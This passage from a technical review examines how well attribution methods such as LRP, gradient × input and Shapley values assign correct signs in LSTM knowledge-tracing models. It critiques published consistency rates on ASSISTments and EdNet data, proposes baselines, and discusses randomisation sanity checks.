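The practical justification for the gate rule is that gates control the flow of information but, in the view of Arras and colleagues, aren't information themselves. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) so treats them as weights that change from one time step to the next. The mathematical justification starts from the nearest point at which the product of gate and signal would be zero. A gate is the output of a $\sigma$ function and never reaches exactly zero, so the signal must be zero at that point. Moving from there to the actual values changes only the signal, so the signal receives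 the relevance.

Other rules split the relevance between the gate and the signal. The proportional rule gives the signal the share $z_s/(z_g+z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the sums for the gate and the signal before their activation functions. If $z_g$ is −2 and $z_s$ is 1, this share is −1, and the signal's relevance changes sign. Splitting the relevance equally avoids this problem, but half of it then travels back through the gate's weights. These weights determine how far the gate opens, not whether the answer raises or lowers the prediction.

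*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared these rules on a task where the correct relevance signs are known. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with one hidden unit, to find two numbers in a sequence and subtract the second from the first. Both numbers were positive, so the first should have positive relevance and the second negative. The table gives the average correlation between each number and its relevance, which should be close to 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

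| Rule or method | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.031 | −0.084 |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 |

This supports Lu and colleagues' choice, at least for a small network with a simple task. The proportional and equal splits also did little better than chance at identifying the words that supported a film review's classification.

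The rule works poorly when an answer acts mainly through a gate. Suppose a wrong answer lowers the forget gate from 0.8 to 0.2, which erases most of the memory of earlier right answers and lowers the forecast. LRP reduces the relevance of those right answers but assigns none of the fall to the wrong answer. If the wrong answer had no other effect, its relevance is zero and it counts as inconsistent.

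### Starting from the logit or the probability

So far, relevance has started from the logit $z$. The alternative is to start from the probability $p$, which is always positive. LRP multiplies the starting value by a series of shares, so this change multiplies every final score by $p/z$. It affects only the scale of the scores when the logit is positive, but reverses every sign when the logit is negative.

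Adding an output bias of −1.5 to the two-answer example, with $\delta = 0$ and a recurrent weight of zero, turns the forecast into one of failure:

| Output bias | Logit | Probability | Starting value | Wrong answer | Right answer | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | logit | −0.66 | 1.35 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | probability | −0.63 | 1.30 | 100% |
| −1.5 | −0.80 | 0.31 | logit | −0.66 | 1.35 | 100% |
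| −1.5 | −0.80 | 0.31 | probability | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0% |

The bias doesn't depend on the student's answers, so it shouldn't affect whether those answers helped or hurt, and it doesn't when we start from the logit. Starting from the probability also makes the scores jump at a forecast of one half. The factor $p/z$ is about 50 for a logit of 0.01 and about −50 for a logit of −0.01, so a tiny change in the forecast flips the sign of large scores.

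A starting relevance that is always positive makes little sense when the network predicts failure. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which introduced LRP, the relevance in every layer adds up to the classifier's output. If a student got every question wrong and the network put the chance of success at 5%, the scores would have to add up to 0.05, so at least one wrong answer would have positive relevance. *Explaining the differences of gait patterns between high and low-mileage runners* measures contributions from the point where the classifier's output is zero and its uncertainty is greatest. For a logit, that point is a predicted probability of one half, whereas a probability of zero means certain failure.

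Work on LSTMs generally starts from the score before it is converted to a probability. Examples are the comparison of methods by Arras and colleagues, *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, and *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (2019). *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* instead starts with a relevance of 1 at the output for the predicted class, and negative relevance then means support for a different class. In a knowledge-tracing network with one output per skill, starting from 1 would reverse the signs whenever the logit was negative, as starting from the probability does.

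The wording of the knowledge-tracing papers suggests that the starting relevance is the predicted probability. Lu and colleagues define it as the value of one dimension of the prediction output $y_t$, and their equation for $y_t$ includes the $\sigma$ function. Their study of the Korean EdNet data calls it "the model's output value", and *Does Large Dataset Matter* calls it "the model's prediction value". Yet the first division in their LRP equations uses the logit as its denominator. Taken literally, the equations divide a positive probability by a negative logit in the negative prediction group, which reverses all the signs in that group.

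The results suggest that the signs were not reversed. On EdNet, Wang and colleagues found that about 56% of the sequences in the negative group had a consistency rate of 90% or above, and fewer than 5% had a rate of 50% or below. If the signs had been reversed, most right answers would have had to lower the predicted chance of success in exactly those records where the network predicted failure, and raise it elsewhere. That is hard to believe, since the same weights produce both kinds of prediction.

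The deletion results support the same conclusion. For correctly predicted sequences in the negative group, Wang and colleagues removed answers in order of relevance, starting with the most negative, and accuracy fell much faster than with random deletions. If the signs were reversed, the first answers removed would have been those that most raised the chance of success. Removing them should have pushed the prediction further below one half, leaving it correct.

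The calculations therefore probably started from the logit, or the code handled negative forecasts in some equivalent way, but this is an inference from the results. The relevances in the seven-question record add up to 1.24, compared with a logit of 1.08 and a probability of 0.746. The biases could account for either gap, so the sum doesn't show which of the two the calculations started from. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), offers data and materials on request, but there seems to be no public code for the experiments. The public code in *LRP for LSTM* comes with a network for classifying film reviews.

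EdNet adds a complication because most of its questions involve several skills. In *Does Large Dataset Matter*, Lu and colleagues average the probabilities for these skills to get the final prediction. If the probabilities are 0.7 for one skill and 0.2 for another, passing relevance back from the average gives both skills a positive share, although only the first has a positive logit. A literal calculation would keep the signs on the first skill's paths and reverse them on the second's, so the total for an answer could have either sign. Anyone repeating the test on such data needs to specify both where relevance starts and how it passes through the average.

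### Gradients, Shapley values and the reference input

Gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, avoids the problem with the starting value. The slope of the probability is the slope of the logit times $p(1-p)$, which is always positive, so both slopes have the same sign. With a one-slot code, the answer's score is the slope for the slot that holds the 1. A positive score means that slightly increasing the 1 would raise the predicted chance of success.

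Gradient × input also differs from LRP in how it treats gates, because its slopes include the effect of an answer on the gates. The two methods agree exactly only when LRP has no stabiliser, and only for some networks with simpler activation functions. Arras and colleagues stress that LSTMs aren't among them. In the two-answer network with a recurrent weight of −4, gradient × input scores the wrong answer −0.41, while LRP scores it 0.10. The gates are fixed in that example, so the difference comes entirely from how the methods handle tanh.

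A slope describes only small changes around the actual input. Integrated gradients instead follows a path from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the slope along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The sign of each score depends on the slope and on whether the input is above or below its reference value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the role of the reference with the function $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. With the reference (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. A reference of (2, 0) would give the first input −½ and the second 1½, although the function and the point are unchanged.

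Shapley-value methods such as SHAP add inputs one at a time and measure how the prediction changes. Reference values replace the inputs not yet added. An input's score is its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. If adding an input raises the prediction in some orders and lowers it in others, the sign of its score depends on which effects are larger in total.

For a student's record, the reference determines what each answer is compared with. Suppose the logit is a sum of separate contributions: 0.30 for a right answer on subtraction, −0.20 for a wrong one, 0.10 for a right answer on rectangles and −0.05 for a wrong one. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then both score an answer as its contribution minus that of its reference.

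| Reference for the answer on rectangles | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No answer (all zeros) | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Same question, opposite mark | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Right answer on subtraction | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Wrong answer on subtraction | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Subtraction, 70% right and 30% wrong | −0.05 | −0.20 |

The right answer on rectangles raises the prediction relative to no answer but lowers it relative to a right answer on a more relevant skill. Both scores are correct for their references, but the consistency test checks their signs against the same "correct" mark, so the first passes and the second fails. A reference with the same question and the opposite mark comes closest to what the test assumes, because the score then shows whether the prediction would have been lower if the student had got this question wrong.

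With a one-slot code, the sign also depends on which slots a researcher counts. When the reference is a right answer on subtraction, integrated gradients assigns 0.10 to the slot for the actual answer and −0.30 to the slot that is filled only in the reference. The sum is −0.20, but a researcher who counts only the slot for the actual answer would record a positive score.

Methods such as GradientSHAP draw many references from the data and average the results. They therefore compare each answer with what other students did at the same position in their records. If most of those students answered correctly, right answers tend to get smaller scores and wrong answers more negative ones. Wang and colleagues prefer gradient × input partly because it needs no reference samples, unlike DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. But multiplying by the input implicitly compares it with zero.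 In a one-slot code, zero means no answer, but in a code with learned vectors, the zero vector may not match any input the network has received.

### Scores with only one sign

Some attribution methods, such as raw attention weights, never produce negative scores, so the consistency test isn't useful for them. Networks with attention combine past answers in a weighted average, and a softmax function makes all the weights positive, with a sum of 1. A large weight means that an answer had a large share in the average, but the answer could have pushed the prediction up or down. If a researcher computed the consistency rate, every right answer would count as consistent and every wrong one as inconsistent. Subtracting the average weight would create negative scores, but they would only mean that an answer received less attention than average.

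Squared gradients are never negative, so the words with the lowest scores are mostly unimportant ones. Arras and colleagues deleted words from misclassified film reviews, starting with the lowest scores. Choosing words by squared gradients was worse at correcting the classification than choosing them at random, because removing unimportant words helped less than removing words that were evidence against the true class.

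Some versions of LRP give all scores the same sign. The $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule, common in image recognition, passes relevance only along positive contributions, and Arras and colleagues note that it produces positive explanations. If the starting value were a negative logit, all the scores would be negative. The rule with the stabiliser, which Lu and colleagues use, keeps contributions of both signs.

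A researcher can also discard signs after computing them. Wang, Lu and Chen (2025), in *Extended LSTMs for Knowledge Tracing*, apply DeepSHAP to a newer kind of LSTM and average the absolute contributions of different groups of answers. They find that wrong answers tend to contribute more than right answers when the skill and position are comparable. This finding concerns only the size of the effects, because the averages would be the same if every sign were reversed.

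## What rates have been measured?

Three papers by one research group report consistency rates for knowledge tracing, using data from two tutoring services. All three use LRP to explain an LSTM's predictions and count only sequences whose last answer the network predicted correctly. The table gives the results for sequences of 15 answers, 14 of which are inputs.

| Study | Data | Sequences tested | Predicted correctly | Share with a rate of 90% or above |
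|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 2020 | ASSISTments | 48,673 | 34,311 | most |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | EdNet | 1,182,824 | 796,969 | about 70% (positive group), about 56% (negative group) |
| Lu and colleagues, 2021 | ASSISTments | 7,143 | 4,972 | nearly 80% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2021 | EdNet | 1,187,377 | 799,857 | about 50% |

The 90% threshold may make these results look further apart than they are. If each sign were right independently of the others, shares of 80%, 70% and 50% would correspond to average rates of about 94%, 92% and 88%.

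### The first experiment

The 2020 experiment used mathematics answers that 4,151 students gave on ASSISTments in the 2009–10 school year. Lu and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The network correctly predicted whether an answer was right 75% of the time and had an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

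Of the 34,311 sequences in the consistency test, 25,005 were in the positive prediction group and 9,306 in the negative group. Most sequences had a rate of 90% or above. Lu and colleagues concluded that this "partially validates" LRP as a way to explain the network's predictions question by question. They tested the sizes of the scores separately by deleting answers. They don't report an average rate, how much the rates varied between the ten runs, or any rate for the other 14,362 sequences, where the network's forecast was wrong.

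According to the column notes in ASSISTments' *2009 2010 assistment data*, a question is marked wrong if the student's first attempt failed or if the student asked for help, so a wrong mark doesn't always mean a wrong answer. When a student asks for help, a negative score counts as consistent even if the student only wanted to check a step.

The journal version of this work, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, uses ASSISTments data from the same year. Its abstract mentions comprehensive evaluations of the method but gives no consistency rates.

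### Overlapping sequences

Some of the sequences in the 2020 test must overlap. The 48,673 sequences of 15 answers contain 730,095 answers in total, but the whole dataset has only 325,637, enough for at most 21,709 sequences without overlap. A test set with a fifth of the data would hold about 4,300 such sequences. Even the ten test sets from the repeated runs would together hold only about 43,400.

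Lu and colleagues don't describe how they cut the records into sequences, but a sliding window would produce roughly the number they report. If the window moves one answer at a time, a student with $n \ge 15$ answers yields $n - 14$ sequences. A fifth of the students with a fifth of the answers would then yield about 53,500 sequences or slightly more. That is 10% above the reported number, and the difference could come from which students ended up in the test set.

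With a sliding window, an answer in the middle of a long record is an input in 14 different sequences. LRP computes a new score for it each time because the prediction changes, but the answer and the network's weights stay the same. The 34,311 rates therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent rates would. Students with long records also get even more weight, since a student with 150 answers would contribute 136 sequences instead of ten.

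Overlap doesn't necessarily raise or lower the average rate, but it makes the result look more precise than it is. Padi and colleagues deal with a similar problem when they estimate the uncertainty of their models' AUC. They randomly sample whole students, with all their answers, instead of treating each answer as a separate observation. The same procedure would work for a consistency rate.

The 2021 test on ASSISTments has a smaller discrepancy. Lu and colleagues set aside 20% of 320,582 answers for testing, which is enough for 4,274 separate sequences, but they report 7,143. They may have used both the validation and test data, which together would have been enough for 7,694. The EdNet numbers are consistent, since a fifth of its 93.4 million answers is 18.7 million and the 1,187,377 sequences need only 17.8 million.

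### Two different results for EdNet

The two papers on EdNet reach different conclusions. Wang and colleagues found the distribution of rates "highly similar" to that for ASSISTments. In *Does Large Dataset Matter*, Lu and colleagues found that far fewer sequences reached 90% on EdNet than on ASSISTments.

Both papers used an LSTM with 200 hidden units that correctly predicted 67% of the test sequences. Wang and colleagues' two groups, weighted by size, put 69% of sequences at or above the threshold, compared with about 50% in *Does Large Dataset Matter*. The balance between positive and negative predictions can't explain this gap, because any mixture of the two groups' rates, 70% and 56%, is above 50%. In *Does Large Dataset Matter*, the negative group made up only 6% of the correctly predicted sequences, so the share in the positive group must have been between about 47% and 53%, whatever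 the result for the negative group. Rounding at the edge of a histogram bin can't explain the gap either, because the possible rates nearest to the threshold are 86% and 93%.

Neither paper explains the difference, and *Does Large Dataset Matter* doesn't cite the other EdNet results. The difference may come from how the two studies handle questions that involve several skills. Lu and colleagues start LRP from the average of the skills' probabilities, while Wang and colleagues start from the output for the "target class(es)", which could mean a separate starting value for each skill. The two networks may also have learned different weights by chance, and neither paper reports how much the rate changes when the same network is retrained.

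Lu and colleagues suggest that LRP works less well on EdNet than on ASSISTments because EdNet has more learners (442,030 compared with 3,091) and longer records. But the two EdNet results differ by 19 percentage points, almost two thirds of the 30-point gap between EdNet and ASSISTments. If a change in procedure or another training run can make that much difference, the comparison is weak evidence that dataset size affects how well LRP works.

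The two datasets differ in more than size. The network predicted less accurately on EdNet (AUC 0.66) than on ASSISTments (AUC 0.73). The type of practice also matters. According to ASSISTments' download page, *This is the 2009-10 data*, each problem set covers one skill, and students finish it by answering three questions correctly in a row. Many of the 14 input answers are therefore likely to be on the same skill as the predicted question, and such answers tend to have larger scores with more stable signs. Researchers could isolate the effect of size by training the same network on a few thousand randomly chosen EdNet learners.

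### Mostly positive predictions

The EdNet rates come from a network that predicted a correct answer for 1,070,551 of the 1,182,824 sequences (91%) in Wang and colleagues' test. Students answered correctly in 66% of the sequences. Always predicting a correct answer would therefore have been right 66% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the network.

The network's AUC of 0.65 shows that its probabilities contain some information, but they rarely fall below one half. When they did, the forecast was correct in 57% of cases, compared with 68% for forecasts of success. The negative group is therefore small and comes from the network's less reliable predictions. Its lower share of highly consistent sequences, 56% compared with 70%, could reflect weaker explanations or a difference in the records. The papers don't report separate rates for right and wrong answers, which would help to distinguish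 these causes.

### Longer sequences

Lu and colleagues also split the EdNet test data into sequences of 50, 100 and 200 answers. The table shows their counts and the position of the tallest bar in each histogram.

| Length | Predicted correctly | Accuracy | Positive group | Tallest bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 799,857 | 67.4% | 94.0% | 90–100% |
| 50 | 229,871 | 68.6% | 94.9% | 90–100% |
| 100 | 107,987 | 68.8% | 95.0% | 80–90% |
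| 200 | 49,577 | 69.2% | 95.0% | 80–90% |

At every length, fewer than 5% of the sequences had a rate below 60%. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that the method is feasible, but they concluded that it becomes less effective for long sequences, based on the shift in the tallest bar and weaker deletion results.

Accuracy rose slightly with length, so worse predictions didn't cause the shift. The balance between the two groups hardly changed, so it wasn't the cause either. Chance could account for part of the shift. The mix of students also changes, since only those with at least 200 answers can contribute a sequence of that length. In total, the longest sequences cover about 80% as many answers as the shortest ones.

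If length does affect the signs, the oldest answers are the most likely source of errors, because their scores are usually close to zero. Lu and colleagues could have checked this by splitting each sequence of 200 into its latest 14 inputs and the 185 before them, and computing a rate for each part. If only the older part had a low rate, the explanation would still give the expected signs for the answers that matter most to the prediction.

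### Repeated rows in the ASSISTments data

Some ASSISTments questions involve more than one skill. The "skill builder" file, which Lu and colleagues used, repeats the student's answer in a separate row for each skill. A student who fails a question on both adding and subtracting therefore has two wrong answers in the record.

When the last input is the first row of an answer and the target is its copy, the network can predict the mark by repeating the one it has just received. Padi and colleagues measured this leak in an uncorrected release of the file. Of its 459,208 rows with a skill, 283,105 were distinct answers and 176,103 were copies. The student's accuracy over the ten preceding rows predicted the marks on the copies with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.674 for the first row of each answer. When Padi and colleagues rebuilt the data without the copies, their model's AUC fell and their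 explanation results changed order. They also cite earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, in which removing the duplicates lowered the reported performance of DKT from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75.

ASSISTments now warns about duplicated records and offers a corrected file with one row per student and question. Lu and colleagues say they filtered out duplicate exercise sequences, but they don't explain how they identified them. Their filter may have removed only some of the duplicates.

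The counts support this suspicion. *Dynamic Key-Value Memory Networks for Knowledge Tracing* (2016) reports the same numbers of students (4,151), answers (325,637) and skills (110) as the 2020 study, for an updated version of the file and after discarding rows without a skill name. Padi and colleagues counted only 283,105 distinct answers, which is 42,532 fewer. If the two releases contain the same underlying answers, at least 13% of the rows in the 2020 study were copies. The 2021 study also used more answers (320,582) than the distinct count. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) excluded both ordinary duplicates and repeats for multiple skills, which left 278,607 records.

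Scaffolding problems, the smaller questions that break a problem into steps, can account for only part of the excess. Cui removed them from the updated file in *DataForSPAKT*, which left 283,104 answers from 4,151 students, 42,533 fewer than in the 2020 study. But Padi and colleagues found only 26,047 scaffolding rows in the uncorrected release. The rest of the difference, more than 16,000 rows, is probably copies.

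The copies could have raised the consistency rate. A network that has learned to repeat the previous mark will give the last input a large positive score if that answer was right and a large negative score if it was wrong. Both signs count as consistent, but they reflect the layout of the file rather than learning. These predictions are usually correct, so the sequences remain in the sample. *KTbench* (Badran and Preisach, 2024) provides evidence that networks learn this shortcut in training and that it can make them worse at predicting answers when they can't see the mark on another copy.

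However, the direct effect on the rate is limited. If 13% of rows are copies, only about 13% of sequences end in one, and the shortcut mainly affects the score of the row just before the copy. A network that relies on the previous row might also give older answers less weight, which would leave more scores near zero and could lower the rate. The total effect is uncertain until someone repeats the test on data without copies.

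To prevent the leak without discarding any skills, Badran and Preisach suggest either hiding the mark in every row of a question except the last or averaging the codes for the question's skills so that each question takes a single step. The network in *Does Large Dataset Matter* also handles each EdNet question in a single step, so its EdNet results shouldn't have this leak. The copies may therefore have contributed to the difference between the two datasets.

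The copied rows also make the sequences less comparable. *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (2025) points out that a fixed-length window covers fewer questions when some questions take up several rows. With 13% copies, 15 rows from ASSISTments would contain about 13 different questions, while 15 steps from EdNet contain 15.

### Expected signs for house prices

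Later work on explanations for knowledge tracing has also tested properties other than the sign. Padi and colleagues checked whether the ranking of inputs by importance was stable and whether removing the most important ones made predictions worse. They ranked inputs by the average size of their scores, so the signs did not affect the ranking.

A test much like the consistency rate appears in work on house prices. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict sale prices in King County, Washington. They expected a larger floor area and a higher building grade to raise the price and more traffic noise to lower it. For pairs of homes $i$ and $j$, they divided the difference in a feature's Shapley values by the difference in the feature itself:

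$$\frac{\phi_i - \phi_j}{x_i - x_j}$$

The result should be positive for floor area and grade, and negative for traffic noise. The "monotonicity rate" is the share of pairs that meet this expectation.

Xu and colleagues compared established ways of computing Shapley values with their own pairwise method, which uses a second real home as the reference. The pairwise method had the highest monotonicity rates for all three features, though they show the rates only in a chart and don't state the percentages. In one example, both attributions had the expected sign. Being 430 square feet smaller than the reference home lowered the predicted price by $27,000, and having traffic noise two units lower raised it by $38,000.

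They interpret the high rates as a sign that the model learned intuitive relationships. But all the methods explained the same forest, so the differences between their rates can't come from what the model learned. A researcher who had used only one of the other methods would have found a lower rate and might have blamed the model.

The treatment of zeros favours the pairwise method. If two homes have the same value for a feature, the pair counts as a match only if the difference in attribution is exactly zero. The pairwise method always gives zero in this case, while the other methods often don't. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs have the same building grade, and the pairwise method and a method that never gives exactly zero both get the direction right for 54 of the other 60. The pairwise method would score 94% and the other method 54%. The effect is probably larger for grade than for floor area,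 because two homes rarely have exactly the same floor area.

Xu and colleagues also found that the monotonicity rate generally rose as the two homes became more similar. Similar homes differ in fewer other features, so those features interfere less. None of the three knowledge-tracing papers made the equivalent comparison, between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question.

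## What would an explanation score if it ignored the model?

How to interpret a consistency rate of 90% depends on what an explanation could score without using the network. Three artificial explanations are useful for comparison: one assigns signs at random, one makes every score positive, and one copies the student's marks.

### Three comparison scores

Random signs match the marks half of the time, so their average rate is 50%. A sequence with 14 inputs passes the 90% threshold if at least 13 signs match. There is one way for all 14 to match and there are 14 ways for exactly 13 to match, out of $2^{14}$ equally likely patterns:

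$$\frac{1+14}{2^{14}} = \frac{15}{16{,}384} \approx 0.09\%$$

About 31 of the 34,311 sequences in the 2020 test would pass.

An explanation that is always positive matches every right answer and no wrong ones, so its match rate equals the share of questions the student answered correctly. In the ASSISTments data that Padi and colleagues cleaned, students answered 65.9% of questions correctly in the 2009 set and 69.7% in the 2012 set, so an always-positive explanation would have those same match rates.

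The share of sequences that pass depends on how the right answers are distributed. If each answer is right with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the share is

$$0.8^{14} + 14 \times 0.8^{13} \times 0.2 \approx 0.044 + 0.154 = 0.198$$

or about 20%. With a probability of 0.7, it is only about 5%. But marks aren't independent, because some students are stronger than others. Suppose half of the sequences come from students who get 95% of answers right and half from students who get 45% right. The overall share of right answers is still 70%, but 42% of the sequences pass.

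The third explanation sets $R_t = 2a_t - 1$, which gives every right answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer a score of −1. Its rate is 100% for every student and every network, and a researcher could compute it before training a network.

| Explanation | Average rate | Sequences that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 50% | 0.09% |
| Always positive, 80% right answers | 80% | 20% |
| Copied marks | 100% | 100% |

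The published pass rates for sequences range from about 50% to nearly 80%, hundreds of times higher than random signs would produce. The always-positive explanation is harder to rule out. About 70% of sequences passed in the positive prediction group on EdNet, and this explanation would match that rate if 70% of the group's sequences contained at least 13 right answers. Those sequences would make up 43% of all tested sequences. If students got 66% of the input answers right overall, the remaining sequences would need to average only 40 to 45% right answers, so the totals don't exclude this.

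The negative group provides better evidence. About 56% of its sequences passed. The always-positive explanation could match this only if the network had predicted failure after at least 13 right answers out of 14 in most of these cases. A network that predicts better than chance is very unlikely to do that.

The published rates don't rule out an explanation that scores every answer positive when the network predicts success and negative when it predicts failure. The $\alpha_1\beta_0$ version of LRP does this if relevance starts from the logit. Such an explanation passes the consistency test when nearly all the answers before a forecast of success are right, or nearly all the answers before a forecast of failure are wrong. Lu and colleagues used a version of LRP that allows both signs, but they don't report the mix of right and wrong answers in each group, so it is unclear how much better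 their explanations did than this simple rule. No consistency rate can rule out an explanation that copies the right and wrong marks, because copying always gets the highest possible score.

### Separate rates for right and wrong answers

The always-positive explanation does well because most answers are right. A researcher can remove this advantage by computing one rate for right answers and one for wrong answers, then averaging the two:

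$$C_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{right answers with positive scores}}{\text{right answers}} + \frac{\text{wrong answers with negative scores}}{\text{wrong answers}}\right)$$

The table applies this class-balanced rate to a record with 12 right answers and 2 wrong ones.

| Explanation | Right answers matched | Wrong answers matched | Consistency rate | Balanced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
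| Always positive | 12/12 | 0/2 | 86% | 50% |
| Always negative | 0/12 | 2/2 | 14% | 50% |
| One error, on a right answer | 11/12 | 2/2 | 93% | 96% |
| One error, on a wrong answer | 12/12 | 1/2 | 93% | 75% |
| Copied marks | 12/12 | 2/2 | 100% | 100% |

An explanation whose attributions all have the same sign now scores 50%, which is also the average score for random signs. But the balanced rate is noisier than the ordinary rate, because half of it depends on two answers. With random signs, its standard deviation for this record is 19 percentage points, compared with 13 for the ordinary rate. The balanced rate is also undefined for records without a wrong answer.

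Pooling the answers of many sequences before computing the two rates solves both problems, but positive and negative predictions should be pooled separately. Suppose the network predicts success after 12 right and 2 wrong answers, and failure after 4 right and 10 wrong ones. An explanation that gives every answer the sign of the network's prediction matches 12 of the 16 right answers and 10 of the 12 wrong ones, so its balanced rate is 79% when the two groups are pooled together, but 50% within each group.

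### Matched random explanations

Random signs are a weak baseline if the explanation being tested has mostly positive scores. A fairer baseline keeps the number of positive and negative scores but shuffles their positions. For a record with 12 right and 2 wrong answers, shuffling 12 positive and 2 negative scores gives an average consistency rate of 76%. There are 91 ways to place the two negative scores, and only one puts both on the wrong answers, so an explanation that matches every answer beats the other 90. For the seven-question record at the start, with five right and two wrong answers, it beats 20 of 21 arrangements. One perfect record is therefore only modest evidence, but a researcher can combine the results from thousands of records.

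In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make a similar comparison for explanations of language models. They keep the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the original prediction remains. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats.

In their example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, which preserves 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the difference. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to random sets. The pair beats 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92%. When random words from other texts fill the gaps instead, the pair's win rate is 68%.

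Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets. When they kept only the selected words and deleted the rest, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, meaning that randomly chosen words preserved the prediction better than the words the explanation ranked highest. The win rate also depended on how they removed words. For one model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement.

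Lu and colleagues used a random comparison when they deleted answers in order of relevance, but not for the consistency rate. A shuffled baseline could be added without any further calculations on the network. It would show whether negative scores fall on wrong answers more often than they would by chance. An explanation that simply copied its signs from the right and wrong marks would still pass, because shuffling tests where the signs fall, not how they were produced.

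### Randomising the network

To distinguish copied marks from an explanation of the network, a researcher has to change the network and see whether the explanation changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed such a test for image classifiers, called the parameter-randomisation test. It replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output to the input, and compares the new attributions with the trained network's after each step. If the attributions stay the same, they can't depend on what the network learned.

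Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same images even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any classifier. The outlines can look like a sensible explanation because they trace the object that a person expects the network to use. Copying the marks in a student's record is equivalent because it also reproduces a feature of the input that people expect to matter.

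When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's layers, the results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison included signs. The sizes of the scores still formed a recognisable bird after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The input determined much of the pattern of sizes, while the signs depended on the learned weights.

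With a one-hot input, the sign of gradient × input depends only on the network's gradient, which is encouraging for a test based on signs. But LRP differs from gradient × input in an LSTM, so the image results don't show how LRP's signs would behave there.

More recent evidence on sizes is less favourable. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one version of the data the watermark was much more common on dogs, in another it was equally common on both, and in a third it was absent. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it no longer indicated the animal.

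Five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, nevertheless highlighted the watermark for all the networks. Whether the test picture had the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of that area, while which version of the training data the network learned from explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues used absolute values, so their results don't cover signs.

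### How researchers judge the randomisation test now

Later work has kept the idea behind the test but questioned its use for ranking methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that pure noise scores extremely well. Two unrelated patterns of noise have little in common, so the difference between them counts as a strong response to the new weights. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse on the test than noisier gradient methods, but better in experiments that measured how hiding parts of the image affected the prediction.

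Randomisation can also leave much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to an empty patch of lake, the patch stays irrelevant whatever weights the top layers have, so an accurate explanation should stay partly the same. In an LSTM, an old answer that the forget gates have almost erased would keep a score near zero even with a random output layer, although the score's sign could change.

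Binder and colleagues also cite work in which integrated gradients failed the test with absolute values but passed with signed values. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this dependence.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) proposed two fixes. One averages the attributions over 50 slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the attributions become more disordered, instead of comparing two images directly.

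The test is still used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among measures of fidelity to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one diagnostic among others and acknowledges the test's shortcomings. It found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between one LRP variant's scores before and after randomising the last three layers of an image classifier. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also runs the test, but leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. Failing the test is a reason to doubt a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method's attributions are accurate.

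### A control for knowledge tracing

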